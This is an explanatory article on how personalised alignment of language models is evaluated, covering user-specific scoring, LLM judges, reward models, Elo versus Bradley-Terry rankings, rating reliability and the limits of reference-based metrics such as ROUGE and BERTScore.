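# Evaluating personalised alignment of language models: why automatic metrics and LLM judges miss what individual users prefer

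## What it means to score a response for one user

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, define personalised preference alignment as tailoring language models to individual users' preferences. Developers usually train the model behind a chatbot on the pooled judgments of many people, so its answers suit most of them reasonably well but are not tailored to any one person. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, add that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness set boundaries for everyone, and that a system adapts to the person only within them. In one of their examples, two people ask about gene editing. One wants efficacy figures and a discussion of off-target effects, while the other wants an analogy that compares it to an eraser for mistakes in a recipe.

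To find out whether a system has managed this, someone has to measure it. The person whose preferences a response should fit is the target user, and the user history is the record of that person's past conversations, texts or choices. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, write the measurement as a function, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

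S = Φ(y; x, H)

Here x is a new request, y is the response under test and H is the user history. Φ (phi) is whatever procedure turns these three into the score S, which Qiu and colleagues scale from 0 to 1. Their H is a list of earlier tasks, each paired with the text the user wrote for it. For a chat assistant, H would mostly contain the user's prompts, the assistant's answers and any reaction to them. An ordinary evaluation leaves H out, so a response gets the same score whoever asked. Including H means the same response to the same request can score high for one user and low for another.

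### General quality and personal fit

General quality is what makes a response good for almost anyone. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, name correctness, relevance and helpfulness. Personal fit is how much better or worse a response suits the target user than its general quality alone predicts. A user's valuation is the sum of the two:

value to the user = general quality + personal fit

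Take two responses to the same request and two users, A and B, with opposite tastes.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quality | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Personal fit for A | −2 | +2 | |
| Value to A | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Personal fit for B | +2 | −2 | |
| Value to B | 9 | 4 | 1 |

If half of all users resemble A and half resemble B, the personal fits cancel and the average values are 7 for response 1 and 6 for response 2. An evaluator that tracks the average therefore picks response 1. That choice is right for B but wrong for A, who values response 2 three points more, even though the evaluator has measured general quality perfectly.

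Whether the order flips depends on how far apart the two responses are in general quality and in fit for the user. Response 1 leads by one point on general quality and trails by four on fit for A, so A prefers response 2. Suppose response 2 contained a bad error and had a general quality of only 2. Its value to A would drop to 4, and A would prefer response 1 as well. An evaluator with no information about A would then predict A's preference correctly. So test pairs with a wide quality gap reveal very little about personalisation, because an evaluator can score well on them by judging general quality alone.

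Guan and colleagues rate a response on several dimensions without regard to the user, multiply each rating by the user's weight for that dimension (between −1 and 1), and add up the products. This suggests that personal fit is the part of the sum that comes from differences between the user's weights and the average person's. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a related model to more than 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers. The average voter mildly likes emoji, but the fitted model implies that 46% of users dislike them, so preferences that go against the average are common, at least in matters of style.

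*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when a developer ignores differences between users, using a subjective question where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its support leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

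### Five substitutes for the user's judgment

Researchers check an evaluator's scores against a ground truth, which would ideally be the target user's own verdict on the response. That verdict is seldom available, so studies use one of five substitutes.

LaMP and LongLaMP, two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule), compare a model's output with the user's real writing. The text is authentic, but it is evidence of how the user writes. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, point out that people in a conversation read responses rather than write them, so there is generally no user-written answer to compare with. The user's other writing is a good substitute when the task is to draft an email in their name. It is much weaker when the task is to explain a tax rule, because someone who writes clipped notes may still want a patient explanation.

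A user's own ratings or choices come closest to measuring how well a response suits that user. PRISM, a public dataset, links the profiles and stated preferences of 1,500 people to their judgments of model answers in live conversations (*PRISM-X*, 2026). Up to four models answered each participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. But ratings cover only the responses a person saw. Each rating also combines general quality and personal fit in one number, so separating them requires an estimate of what other people would have thought of the same answer. PRISM also has few ratings per person, since the median participant held six conversations.

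Asking people what they want takes less work than collecting their ratings. Before their conversations, PRISM participants scored the importance of attributes such as being factual, creative or safe. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared seven of these stated priorities with 29,347 ratings by 1,396 participants. Each attribute was measured from the text alone, with factual content, for example, measured by counting numbers and capitalised words. Participants who gave an attribute higher priority put almost no extra weight on its text measure when they rated answers. The average difference was 0.09 rating points per standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They did, however, favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute. Stated priorities therefore carry some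 information, but more about impressions such as "this seems factual" than about features a program can count. Concrete requests were more informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

A researcher can also invent the user. The designer chooses the preferences first, and a program or language model then generates a history to match. In APM, the benchmark by Spohn and colleagues, a user might write enthusiastic prompts, and a hidden random table might link enthusiasm to a taste for persuasive answers. The designer then knows the right answer exactly, for any number of users, but that answer doesn't come from a real person's judgment. Success shows that a system recovered the planted rule, but it doesn't show whether real people reveal their tastes in the same way.

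The last substitute is a third-party annotator, who rates a response on the user's behalf, working from the user's history or a short profile of them. The annotator has no direct access to what the user likes, which Qiu and colleagues call an "inferential gap". Annotators can therefore substitute their own taste without anyone noticing. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally try out models, annotators compared answers to coding requests from the viewpoint of a persona, a profile of an invented or typical person. They called the work "difficult" and "exhaustive", and some admitted to skimming. Agreement between annotators on personalised prompts was no better than chance, though the sample was very small.

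Researchers have chosen substitutes largely because they are convenient. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 personalisation papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. All 31 included tests without live users, 18 of them on synthetic users, and two also included studies with real end users.

### How evaluators produce scores

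Four kinds of instrument can serve as Φ. One is a text-overlap metric, which compares the response with a reference text. ROUGE and BLEU count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a paraphrase can still score well.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a response or choose between responses. In pointwise judging, it scores one response on its own. The prompt in *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) gives the judge a user preference, a query, a response and scoring criteria, and asks for a score from 1 to 5 with a very short reason. In pairwise judging, the judge chooses between two responses shown side by side. One prompt in *P-GenRM* (2026) gives the judge the user's self-description and responses the user preferred in the past, and the judge returns the number of the better response with a rationale.

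A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, each checked separately against the response. In Qiu and colleagues' version, each check gives a yes or no, and S is the share of criteria the response satisfies. A response that meets three of four criteria scores 0.75.

A reward model is a model trained to give a response a score that stands in for human preference. Barreto and colleagues set out the usual assumption behind the training, the Bradley-Terry model:

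P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

The reward r is the model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50% and a lead of one point gives 73% for every user, because the formula has no variable for who the user is.

The earlier example shows the effect of that omission. If the values in the table are treated as rewards, user A, for whom response 1 is three points worse, picks it about 5% of the time, and user B picks it more than 99% of the time. Pooling equal numbers of their votes gives a split of roughly 52 to 48 in favour of response 1. A reward model trained on the pool would score the two responses nearly equally, with a slight lead for response 1, and would apply the same scores to every user. A system that followed those scores would serve the response the user prefers in 52% of choices,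 compared with 97% for a system that had information about which user was asking. Barreto and colleagues prove more generally that choosing after learning who the user is can never do worse on average than choosing before.

### How to read agreement figures

Studies check an evaluator by comparing its output with ground truth. For pairs of responses, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the evaluator gives the higher score to the response marked better in the ground truth. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50% on average.

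Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, since two raters who nearly always say "no" will agree most of the time without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) had three people and five language models label whether a given fact about a user should affect the answer to a given prompt. Average kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.426 between people, 0.597 between models and 0.300 between models and people. The people marked about 20% of the facts as ones that should affect the answer, while the models marked between 40% and 60%.

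The models say yes more often than people do, which may account for a good part of the mismatch behind the 0.300. If a person says yes 20% of the time and a model 50% of the time, they agree by chance in 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 50% of cases, so a kappa of 0.3 corresponds to 65% raw agreement. With rates that far apart, they could agree in at most 70% of cases, which caps kappa at 0.4. Judges can also agree well with one another, as the 0.597 shows, and still differ from people.

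For scores on a scale, many studies report Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two rankings match, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order. Because only the order matters, a judge that rates every response one point too high gets the same correlation as one that doesn't. In the example with users A and B, which has only two responses to rank, an evaluator that tracks the average has a correlation of 1 with B and −1 with A. When Zhang and colleagues asked their annotators how much they preferred a personalised response to a generic one (produced without any information about the user), the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. Reward models trained on such ratings reached about 0.3.

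### Why long histories make scoring harder

If H held a complete and current list of preferences, Φ's task would be fairly easy, but real histories contain few explicit statements. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built test users from more than a million social-media events, resampled from the pooled records of small groups of real people. About 5% of the signals were explicit, such as likes and comments. The rest were implicit, such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it. A skipped post may mean that the person disliked it or was busy. *PersonaMem-v3* accepted a long-term preference only after the equivalent of 20 likes or 100 lingering views. Chat histories will have a different mix of signals, but the problem of interpretation is similar.

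The evidence is also scattered. These histories average about 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the passages relevant to any one request may be a tiny part of that. Supplying more of the history does not necessarily help. *APeB* (2026) reports no improvement in predicting which item a person would choose when the history grew from 60 records to 240.

The right response for a user also depends on context. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) describe a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. The pour-over is the right suggestion if the user's payment wristband has enough credit for it, but the wrong one if the credit covers only the self-serve urn, even though the user's taste hasn't changed. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a person's weights can shift in this way, and that most studies still treat them as constant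 because shifting weights are complicated to model.

Preferences also change over time. They strengthen, fade, become more specific or reverse, and an interest tied to a trip or a purchase can disappear afterwards. One contrary signal late in a user's history might be noise or the start of a lasting change, and often only later behaviour shows which it was. Qiu and colleagues argue that existing evaluation methods fail to capture preferences embedded in such histories.

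## How far individual preferences depart from the average, and how well that can be measured

How much an evaluator loses by ignoring the target user depends on how much users differ. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tried to measure these differences using votes on pairs of anonymous answers from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The public dataset holds votes from 13,383 people, and they kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. They used each person's votes to rank the models that person had voted on, from a pool of 20. They then computed Spearman's correlation between each personal ranking and the ranking from everybody's votes.

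The correlations depended heavily on the method for turning votes into a ranking. They averaged 0.43 under a method called Elo, but only 0.04 under the Bradley-Terry model. Under Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1, which the abstract describes as "near-zero or negative". Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, already cites these figures as evidence that human rankings depend on who votes. If 0.04 were the true figure, knowing what people like on average would reveal almost nothing about what a typical user likes.

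### Two ways to turn votes into a ranking

Elo comes from chess. Every model starts with a rating R of 1000 points. Before each vote between models a and b, the method computes an expected score for a:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a) / 400))

Equal ratings give an expected score E of 0.5, and a lead of 100 points gives 0.64. After the vote, a's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The study set K, the step size, to 32, so when two new models meet, the winner rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984.

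Suppose the same two models meet again and the loser wins. The first winner loses about 17.5 points and ends at 998.5. If the same two votes had come in the opposite order, it would have ended at 1001.5. *PARIKSHA* (2024) explains that Elo gives recent games more weight because they are better evidence of a player's current skill. That makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't change between votes. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) lists insensitivity to match order among the properties a ranking method should have, and tests Elo by averaging the ratings over many shuffled orders.

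Bradley-Terry uses all the votes at once, so their order makes no difference. It gives each model a strength β, and the probability that a beats b is:

P(a beats b) = β_a / (β_a + β_b)

This is the same model as the reward formula in the previous section, with r equal to the logarithm of β. Fitting it means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. If a has won three of its four votes against b, and neither has been compared with any other model, the best fit makes a three times as strong as b.

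The fit fails when a model has won every vote. If model a has had only one vote, against model b, and won it, every increase in a's estimated strength makes that result slightly more probable, so the estimate has no upper limit and grows until the software stops it. Elo would add only 16 points for the same win.

This is rare in a large pool of votes, but it must be common in the votes of one person. The 115 users asked an average of 59 different questions each, ranging from 25 to 380. Twenty models form 190 possible pairs, so 59 votes cover less than a third of them even if no pair repeats, and each model appears in about six votes on average.

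### Why the two methods disagree

Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry captures nuances of individual preference, while Elo smooths them "toward the aggregate". That explanation doesn't fit their method, which computes each user's Elo ratings from that user's votes alone. Any smoothing therefore pulls the models' ratings towards their common starting value of 1000, which doesn't reflect what the crowd prefers.

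Users' Elo rankings have a mean correlation of 0.43 with the crowd's (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.48), whereas the mean would be about zero if their preferences were unrelated to the crowd's. The votes therefore contain a good deal of agreement with the crowd, but the Bradley-Terry rankings lose nearly all of it, with a mean correlation of only 0.04. The most likely cause is sparse voting records, since a model with one lucky win can reach the top of a Bradley-Terry ranking but stays near the middle under Elo. It is doubtful, however, that sparse records could lower the average as far as 0.04. Running both methods on simulated users who share the crowd's preferences exactly would test this, but the study includes no such check. Until someone does this, the 0.04 seems to reflect the method more than people's preferences, and the Elo figure is the one worth examining.

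### How much of the divergence is noise

A win rate p computed from n votes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that wins about half its votes, 25 votes give a standard error of √(0.25/25) = 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 30% to 70%. This assumes that all 25 of the user's votes involve that one model. If the votes are spread over 20 models, each model appears 2.5 times on average, and the standard error rises to 0.32. The average user has about six appearances per model, which gives a standard error of about 0.21.

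Rankings based on so few votes will differ from the crowd's even when the user has the same preferences. If one model is 100 Elo points above another, a user who agrees with the crowd will prefer it 64% of the time. After three direct comparisons, the worse model will be ahead about 30% of the time.

Chance alone would also produce some of the more extreme individual results. When 20 models are ordered at random, the correlation with a fixed ranking averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23. Among 115 random orderings, the lowest correlation would typically be near −0.6. The lowest Bradley-Terry correlation in the study was −0.55, so it is weak evidence that any individual's preferences are opposed to the average.

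Noise lowers the average correlation too, by an amount that depends on reliability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, defines this as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things measured. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the effect on a correlation between two sets of scores, A and B:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

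If one user's ranking has a reliability of 0.20 and the crowd's has a reliability of 0.95, a true correlation of 0.5 between them appears as about 0.22. This is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is about 0.44.

A reliability of 0.20 is plausible for the average user. If the user's true win rates for the 20 models have a standard deviation of 0.10, their variance is 0.010. A standard error of 0.21 adds noise with a variance of about 0.042, so real differences make up 0.010/0.052, or 19%, of the total variance. The reliability is higher if the models differ more in quality.

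Dividing the observed 0.43 by the square root gives the true correlation that would have produced it:

| Reliability of a user's ranking | True correlation with the crowd |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.49 |

At the top of the table, users share the crowd's ranking almost perfectly and nearly all the measured divergence is noise, while at the bottom most of it is real. These figures are rough because the formula is only approximate for rank correlations and the correction is unstable when reliability is low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a simulation in which corrected estimates of a true correlation of 0.80 ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72.

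One could find out which row applies by splitting each user's votes at random into two halves, ranking the models from each half and measuring how well the two rankings agree. Another check would be whether the people with the most votes agree more closely with the crowd, as they should if the divergence is mostly noise. Gârbacea and colleagues report neither check. Repeating the study on other votes would be difficult, since the Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify the voter. Raising reliability from 0.20 to 0.80 would also take 16 times as many votes, or about 940 for the average user, according to the Spearman-Brown formula, which relates a test's reliability to its length.

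The study does have some evidence that users really differ. The researchers trained neural networks to predict a user's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of that user's prompts. On 18 users left out of the training, the error was 35% lower for Elo ratings and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry ratings than when they predicted the average ratings for everyone. However, they chose the design of the networks by its error on those 18 users, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

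The importance of topics also makes personal rankings harder to interpret, because two people with identical tastes could rank models differently if they ask for different things. Someone who mostly asks about code will rank models by how well they code, and someone who mostly asks for stories will rank them by how well they write stories. They would have good reason to choose different models, but the difference in their rankings wouldn't reflect a difference in personal fit.

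### How often people repeat their own choice

Collecting more votes reduces sampling error, but a user might not vote the same way twice. When a user who normally likes short answers picks a long one, the vote could reflect a real preference about that request or a passing whim. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, one vote isn't enough to tell which, so evaluators have to ask the same person the same question again.

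*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people repeat their own preferences. Participants compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample was small, so the 68% figure has a standard error of at least five percentage points. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a failure to repeat, so a forced choice might have given a higher rate.

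The highest accuracy an evaluator could reach in predicting these choices can be above 68%. Suppose that in every pair the person favours one response and would pick it 80% of the time. Two separate choices between the same two responses then match in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. An evaluator that always names the favoured response is right 80% of the time, because its prediction is compared with only one noisy choice.

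Suppose instead that the person has a firm preference in 36% of pairs and chooses at random in the rest. Their repeated choices again match in 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of cases, but the best possible evaluator is now right only 68% of the time. The ceiling therefore lies between 68% and 80%, and the repeat rate alone can't narrow that range. This limit applies equally to an LLM judge, a third-party annotator or a program that simulates the user.

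For strong preferences, the same calculation puts the ceiling between 74% and 85%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a reward model that predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, and describes this as approaching the participants' own consistency of 73.9%. The model's accuracy may be close to the ceiling or as much as 12 points below it. An LLM judge given the user's stored memories was right 58.1% of the time, far below either bound, so the users' inconsistency alone can't explain its errors.

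How consistently people repeat their answers depends a great deal on the question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), most participants gave the same answer to repeated moral scenarios more than 90% of the time, averaged over easy and controversial scenarios. On the controversial scenarios alone, individual rates ranged from 50% to 100%. Choices between two competent chatbot answers are also often close, which would fit the low repeat rate for slight preferences.

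Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings have no preference behind them. They searched PRISM, the dataset of 1,500 people's ratings, for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One participant rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100, and it is unlikely that anyone would hold a stable opinion about such a greeting. In other cases, people seem to form a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. One participant gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

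People may also respond to something other than the words. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compared answers that a chatbot wrote out on screen with stored answers that appeared at once. The stored answers won only 22% of the 474 votes that produced a winner. The penalty remained when the analysis compared appearances of the same text, yet voters justified their choices by calling the instant answers incomplete, superficial or incorrect. If one model's answers always appear in the less popular way, collecting more votes makes its score more precise but leaves it undeservedly low.

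The evaluator also adds noise. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that even the most consistent LLM judge on a set of chat questions gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Spearman's formula accounts for the reliability of both the judge and the user, so inconsistency in either lowers the agreement between them.

### Borrowing information from other users

The obvious remedy for sparse data is to collect more of it, but that quickly gets expensive. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics. Partial pooling makes better use of the votes already available by combining a user's own record with everyone else's:

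estimate = w × user's own average + (1 − w) × average of all users

w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of votes the user has cast, and k is the noise variance of a single vote divided by the variance of true preferences across users. The fewer votes there are from a user, the closer the estimate stays to the general average.

Suppose a model wins 60% of votes overall, and users' true win rates for it have a standard deviation of 0.10. The noise variance of one vote is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the variance across users is 0.01, so their ratio, k, is 24. A user who has picked the model in one of five votes has a raw win rate of 20%. That rate gets a weight w of only 5/(5 + 24) = 0.17, and the overall 60% gets the rest, so the estimate of the user's true win rate is 53%. With 20 wins in 100 votes, the raw rate is still 20%, but w rises to 0.81 and the estimate drops to 28%.

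A hierarchical Bradley-Terry model applies this idea to a whole ranking. It treats the model strengths estimated for each user as variations on a common set. This also prevents runaway estimates, because one lucky win can't move a model far from its average position. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) built a dataset of clinicians' judgments on mental healthcare tasks. It used a model of this type, with separate parameters for each annotator, to preserve differences between annotators without overfitting to a few answers.

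Pooling can also show how much users differ, even when it can't estimate any one user's preferences precisely. The variance of users' observed win rates is the variance of their true win rates plus the variance from sampling error. If 25 votes per user give win rates with a standard deviation of 0.12, and sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.10, the true standard deviation is √(0.0144 − 0.0100), or about 0.07. An estimate like this would have been more informative than 115 separate rankings for the question Gârbacea and colleagues asked.

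All of this assumes that users come from one population, usually with a bell-shaped spread of tastes. If half of users love emoji and half hate them, the average describes almost nobody, but a new user's estimate still starts from that average. The votes also have to come from a representative sample of users. The 115 people in the Arena study made up less than 1% of voters, and people who vote dozens of times may not have typical tastes.

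Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A hierarchical model treats inconsistent ratings as noise around a real preference, but a person who rates the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have no preference to estimate. They also report that in a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. Pooling would therefore mix a systematic difference into everyone's estimates.

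Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate for a user with five votes is based mostly on other people's opinions. A more specific estimate requires other evidence about the user, such as their writing.

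## Comparing a response with a text the user wrote

Users often leave far more writing than ratings. A researcher can build a test from their existing emails, reviews and posts without asking them anything. The researcher hides one text that a user wrote, called the reference text, has a model write its own version from the same starting information, and measures how similar the two are.

### How the formulas work

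ROUGE-1 counts the words that the output and the reference share. Precision is the fraction of the output's words that match, recall is the fraction of the reference's words that match, and the usual score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the user's review of a kettle is "solid kettle, boils fast, lid sticks". One model writes "The kettle boils fast, but the lid sticks". Five of its eight words appear in the six-word review, so precision is 0.63, recall is 0.83 and F1 is 0.71. Another model writes "Good kettle, quick boil, sticky lid". This makes the same three points in the user's clipped style, but it shares only "kettle" and "lid" with the review, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.33.

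Some software strips word endings before comparing texts. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) does this with Porter stemming, a standard procedure under which "boil" matches "boils". Stemming raises the clipped review's score to 0.50, still well behind. The ROUGE-L variant measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here it gives the same scores as ROUGE-1 because the shared words come in the same order.

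BLEU, which comes from machine translation, uses precision alone but applies it to phrases:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Each p is the fraction of the output's one-, two-, three- or four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The brevity penalty lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. For the full-sentence kettle review, the four fractions are 5/8, 3/7, 1/6 and 0/5. The last fraction makes the product zero, so implementations often add small counts when scoring short texts.

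BERTScore compares the meanings of words, using a language model called BERT to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Recall is the average similarity between each word in the reference and the output word with the closest vector. Precision is the same average calculated from each output word to its closest reference word. "Quick" can now get credit for matching "fast", so the clipped review should lose much less for its different vocabulary.

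### From LaMP to current practice

*LaMP*, by Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, set the pattern for personalised generation in 2023. Three of its seven tasks, such as predicting how many stars a user gave a product, have a fixed set of answers. The other four ask for a short text: a journalist's headline, a researcher's paper title, an employee's email subject or a reworded tweet. The model gets the article or email and earlier examples by the same author, and ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L compare its output with what that author wrote. The tasks use short texts partly for convenience, because Salemi and colleagues considered ROUGE and BLEU well suited to them and warned that long texts have no definitive reference.

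A year later, *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to emails, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. Its stated goal was to maximise similarity to the user's expected output. Although the product reviews averaged about 300 tokens, the paper kept ROUGE and added METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems.

The models have changed a great deal since then, but the scoring has changed much less. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) follows LaMP's default protocol, and *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses the same two ROUGE scores for headlines, titles and tweets written by the recent Qwen3.5-9B. Researchers who study evaluation itself have largely moved towards LLM judges and rubrics that need no reference. In *PREF*, for example, Fu, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) argue that word-overlap scores correlate weakly with human judgment when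 a task has many equally valid answers.

### One text among many acceptable ones

In the kettle example, the user could just as easily have written "good kettle, quick boil, sticky lid", which would have changed the two models' scores. The reference is one of many texts this person might have written, but the score counts every difference from it as an error.

The reference may also contain details that a model can't predict. If nothing in the request mentions the lid, matching the user's style won't produce "lid sticks". Kumar and colleagues reduce this problem by supplying the product description, the user's star rating and a detailed summary of the user's experience. But a model can then overlap considerably with the reference by reusing words from that input. When Kumar and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the user's earlier reviews, its ROUGE-1 score rose only from 0.275 to 0.286. For Reddit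 posts, personalisation raised GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 score from 0.277 to 0.290 but lowered its ROUGE-L score from 0.140 to 0.137, so whether it helped depends on which score is used.

Averaging over thousands of users reduces the randomness in a comparison between two systems. It doesn't remove a bias against systems that phrase things differently from the references, or make the score for one user's response more trustworthy.

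### Topic and meaning outweigh style

Words about the subject make up a large part of most texts, so a system can raise its ROUGE score by getting the topic right. LaMP's own results show how much this matters. Salemi and colleagues trained a small model on each task and varied the example they added to its prompt. These are the ROUGE-1 scores for users who did not appear in the training data:

| Example added to the prompt | Headlines | Paper titles | Email subjects | Tweets |
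|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| Random, from any user | 0.159 | 0.408 | 0.473 | 0.510 |
| Random, from the target user | 0.162 | 0.409 | 0.486 | 0.514 |
| Most relevant, from the target user | 0.173 | 0.440 | 0.586 | 0.524 |

The last row gives the better of two search methods. For email subjects, the full gain is 0.207. An example from any user accounts for 0.094 of it, presumably by showing the model what a subject line looks like. Taking the example from the target user adds only 0.013, and choosing one on a related topic adds another 0.100, probably because emails in one thread share a subject line, so the search sometimes retrieves the answer almost word for word. In the other three tasks too, choosing a related example adds more than taking one from the target user.

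The pattern is weaker when the test uses later texts by users who were already in the training data. For tweets, a random example from the target user adds 0.031 to ROUGE over a random example from anyone, and relevance adds just 0.003. Something personal to the user, perhaps style or favourite subjects, does raise ROUGE in this test. All these figures come from single runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

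BERTScore accounts for differences in wording but can make this problem worse. Its vectors mostly represent what words mean in context, and a curt answer and a chatty one can mean the same thing. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, had a model answer the same request with and without a sample of an author's writing. The two outputs had a much higher BERTScore similarity than texts by two different people, which makes it hard to tell them apart with this metric. Spohn and colleagues found a related problem when they used a general text encoder, a model that turns a whole passage into one vector, to find users with similar styles. The encoder often matched people who had asked about the same topics.

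### Writing like a user and writing for a user

None of these formulas has a variable for the reader, so the reference text is the only source of information about the target user. If two people ask the same question, the same response can score differently for each of them only if their reference texts differ. The reference text represents a user's preferences only if the user wants to read what they would have written.

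Comparing a response with a text the user wrote assumes that users prefer responses that resemble their own writing. This is reasonable for ghostwriting, where a draft close to the user's own text saves editing, although a person writing in a second language may want a draft that reads better than anything they have written before. The assumption is doubtful for advice and explanation, since someone who writes tersely may still want a full answer.

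LaMP's headline-generation task shows how easily the two purposes can be confused. Salemi and colleagues state that it personalises for authors rather than readers, and describe the journalist as balancing accuracy, appeal to readers and a personal identity. A system that does well on the task has learned to write headlines like a particular journalist, but its score doesn't measure whether a particular subscriber would want to read them.

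A reference text can represent a reader if the reader writes it for that purpose. Microsoft's PENS dataset contains such references for news headlines. 103 English speakers each picked 50 articles that interested them from a list of 1,000. Each then wrote the headline they would have preferred for 200 articles, without seeing the originals. This produced about four personal headlines per article. These references are closer to what a reader wants, but they are expensive to collect and practical only for very short texts. A cheaper option might be to use responses the user approved, which Salemi and colleagues include in their definition of a user's history, along with outputs the user produced. Approved responses would be evidence of the user's taste as a reader, but LaMP's four writing tasks contain only texts that users wrote.

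Replacing the metric doesn't necessarily remove the assumption that users prefer responses that resemble their own writing. Qiu and colleagues criticise ROUGE and BERTScore for relying on a single reference, yet they train their rubrics to score the user's own text above personalised model outputs. That suits the writing tasks they test, but in a chat assistant it would conflate how users write with what they want to read.

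### Comparing differences between outputs with differences between users

When each article has several readers, a researcher can check whether a system's outputs differ between people as much as those people's preferences do. Dasgupta, Chander and colleagues (2024), in *PerSEval*, explain why ordinary accuracy does not measure this. Suppose Alice follows civilian distress in a war and Bob follows the battles, and their ideal summaries have 20 words each and no words in common. If a system gives both of them the same 40-word summary combining the two, it has perfect recall for each reader, although half of it is useless to each. It scores an F1 of 0.67 for both without any personalisation.

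EGISES, a measure from 2023, compares distances instead. Leaving out a weighting step, the calculation for two readers of the same article is:

responsiveness = smaller distance / larger distance

Responsiveness compares the distance between the summaries two readers wanted with the distance between the summaries the system gave them. If the readers' summaries are 0.6 apart and the system's summaries are 0.3 apart, responsiveness is 0.5. A system that gives everyone the same summary has a responsiveness close to zero whenever readers want different summaries. EGISES is one minus the average responsiveness, so a lower score is better.

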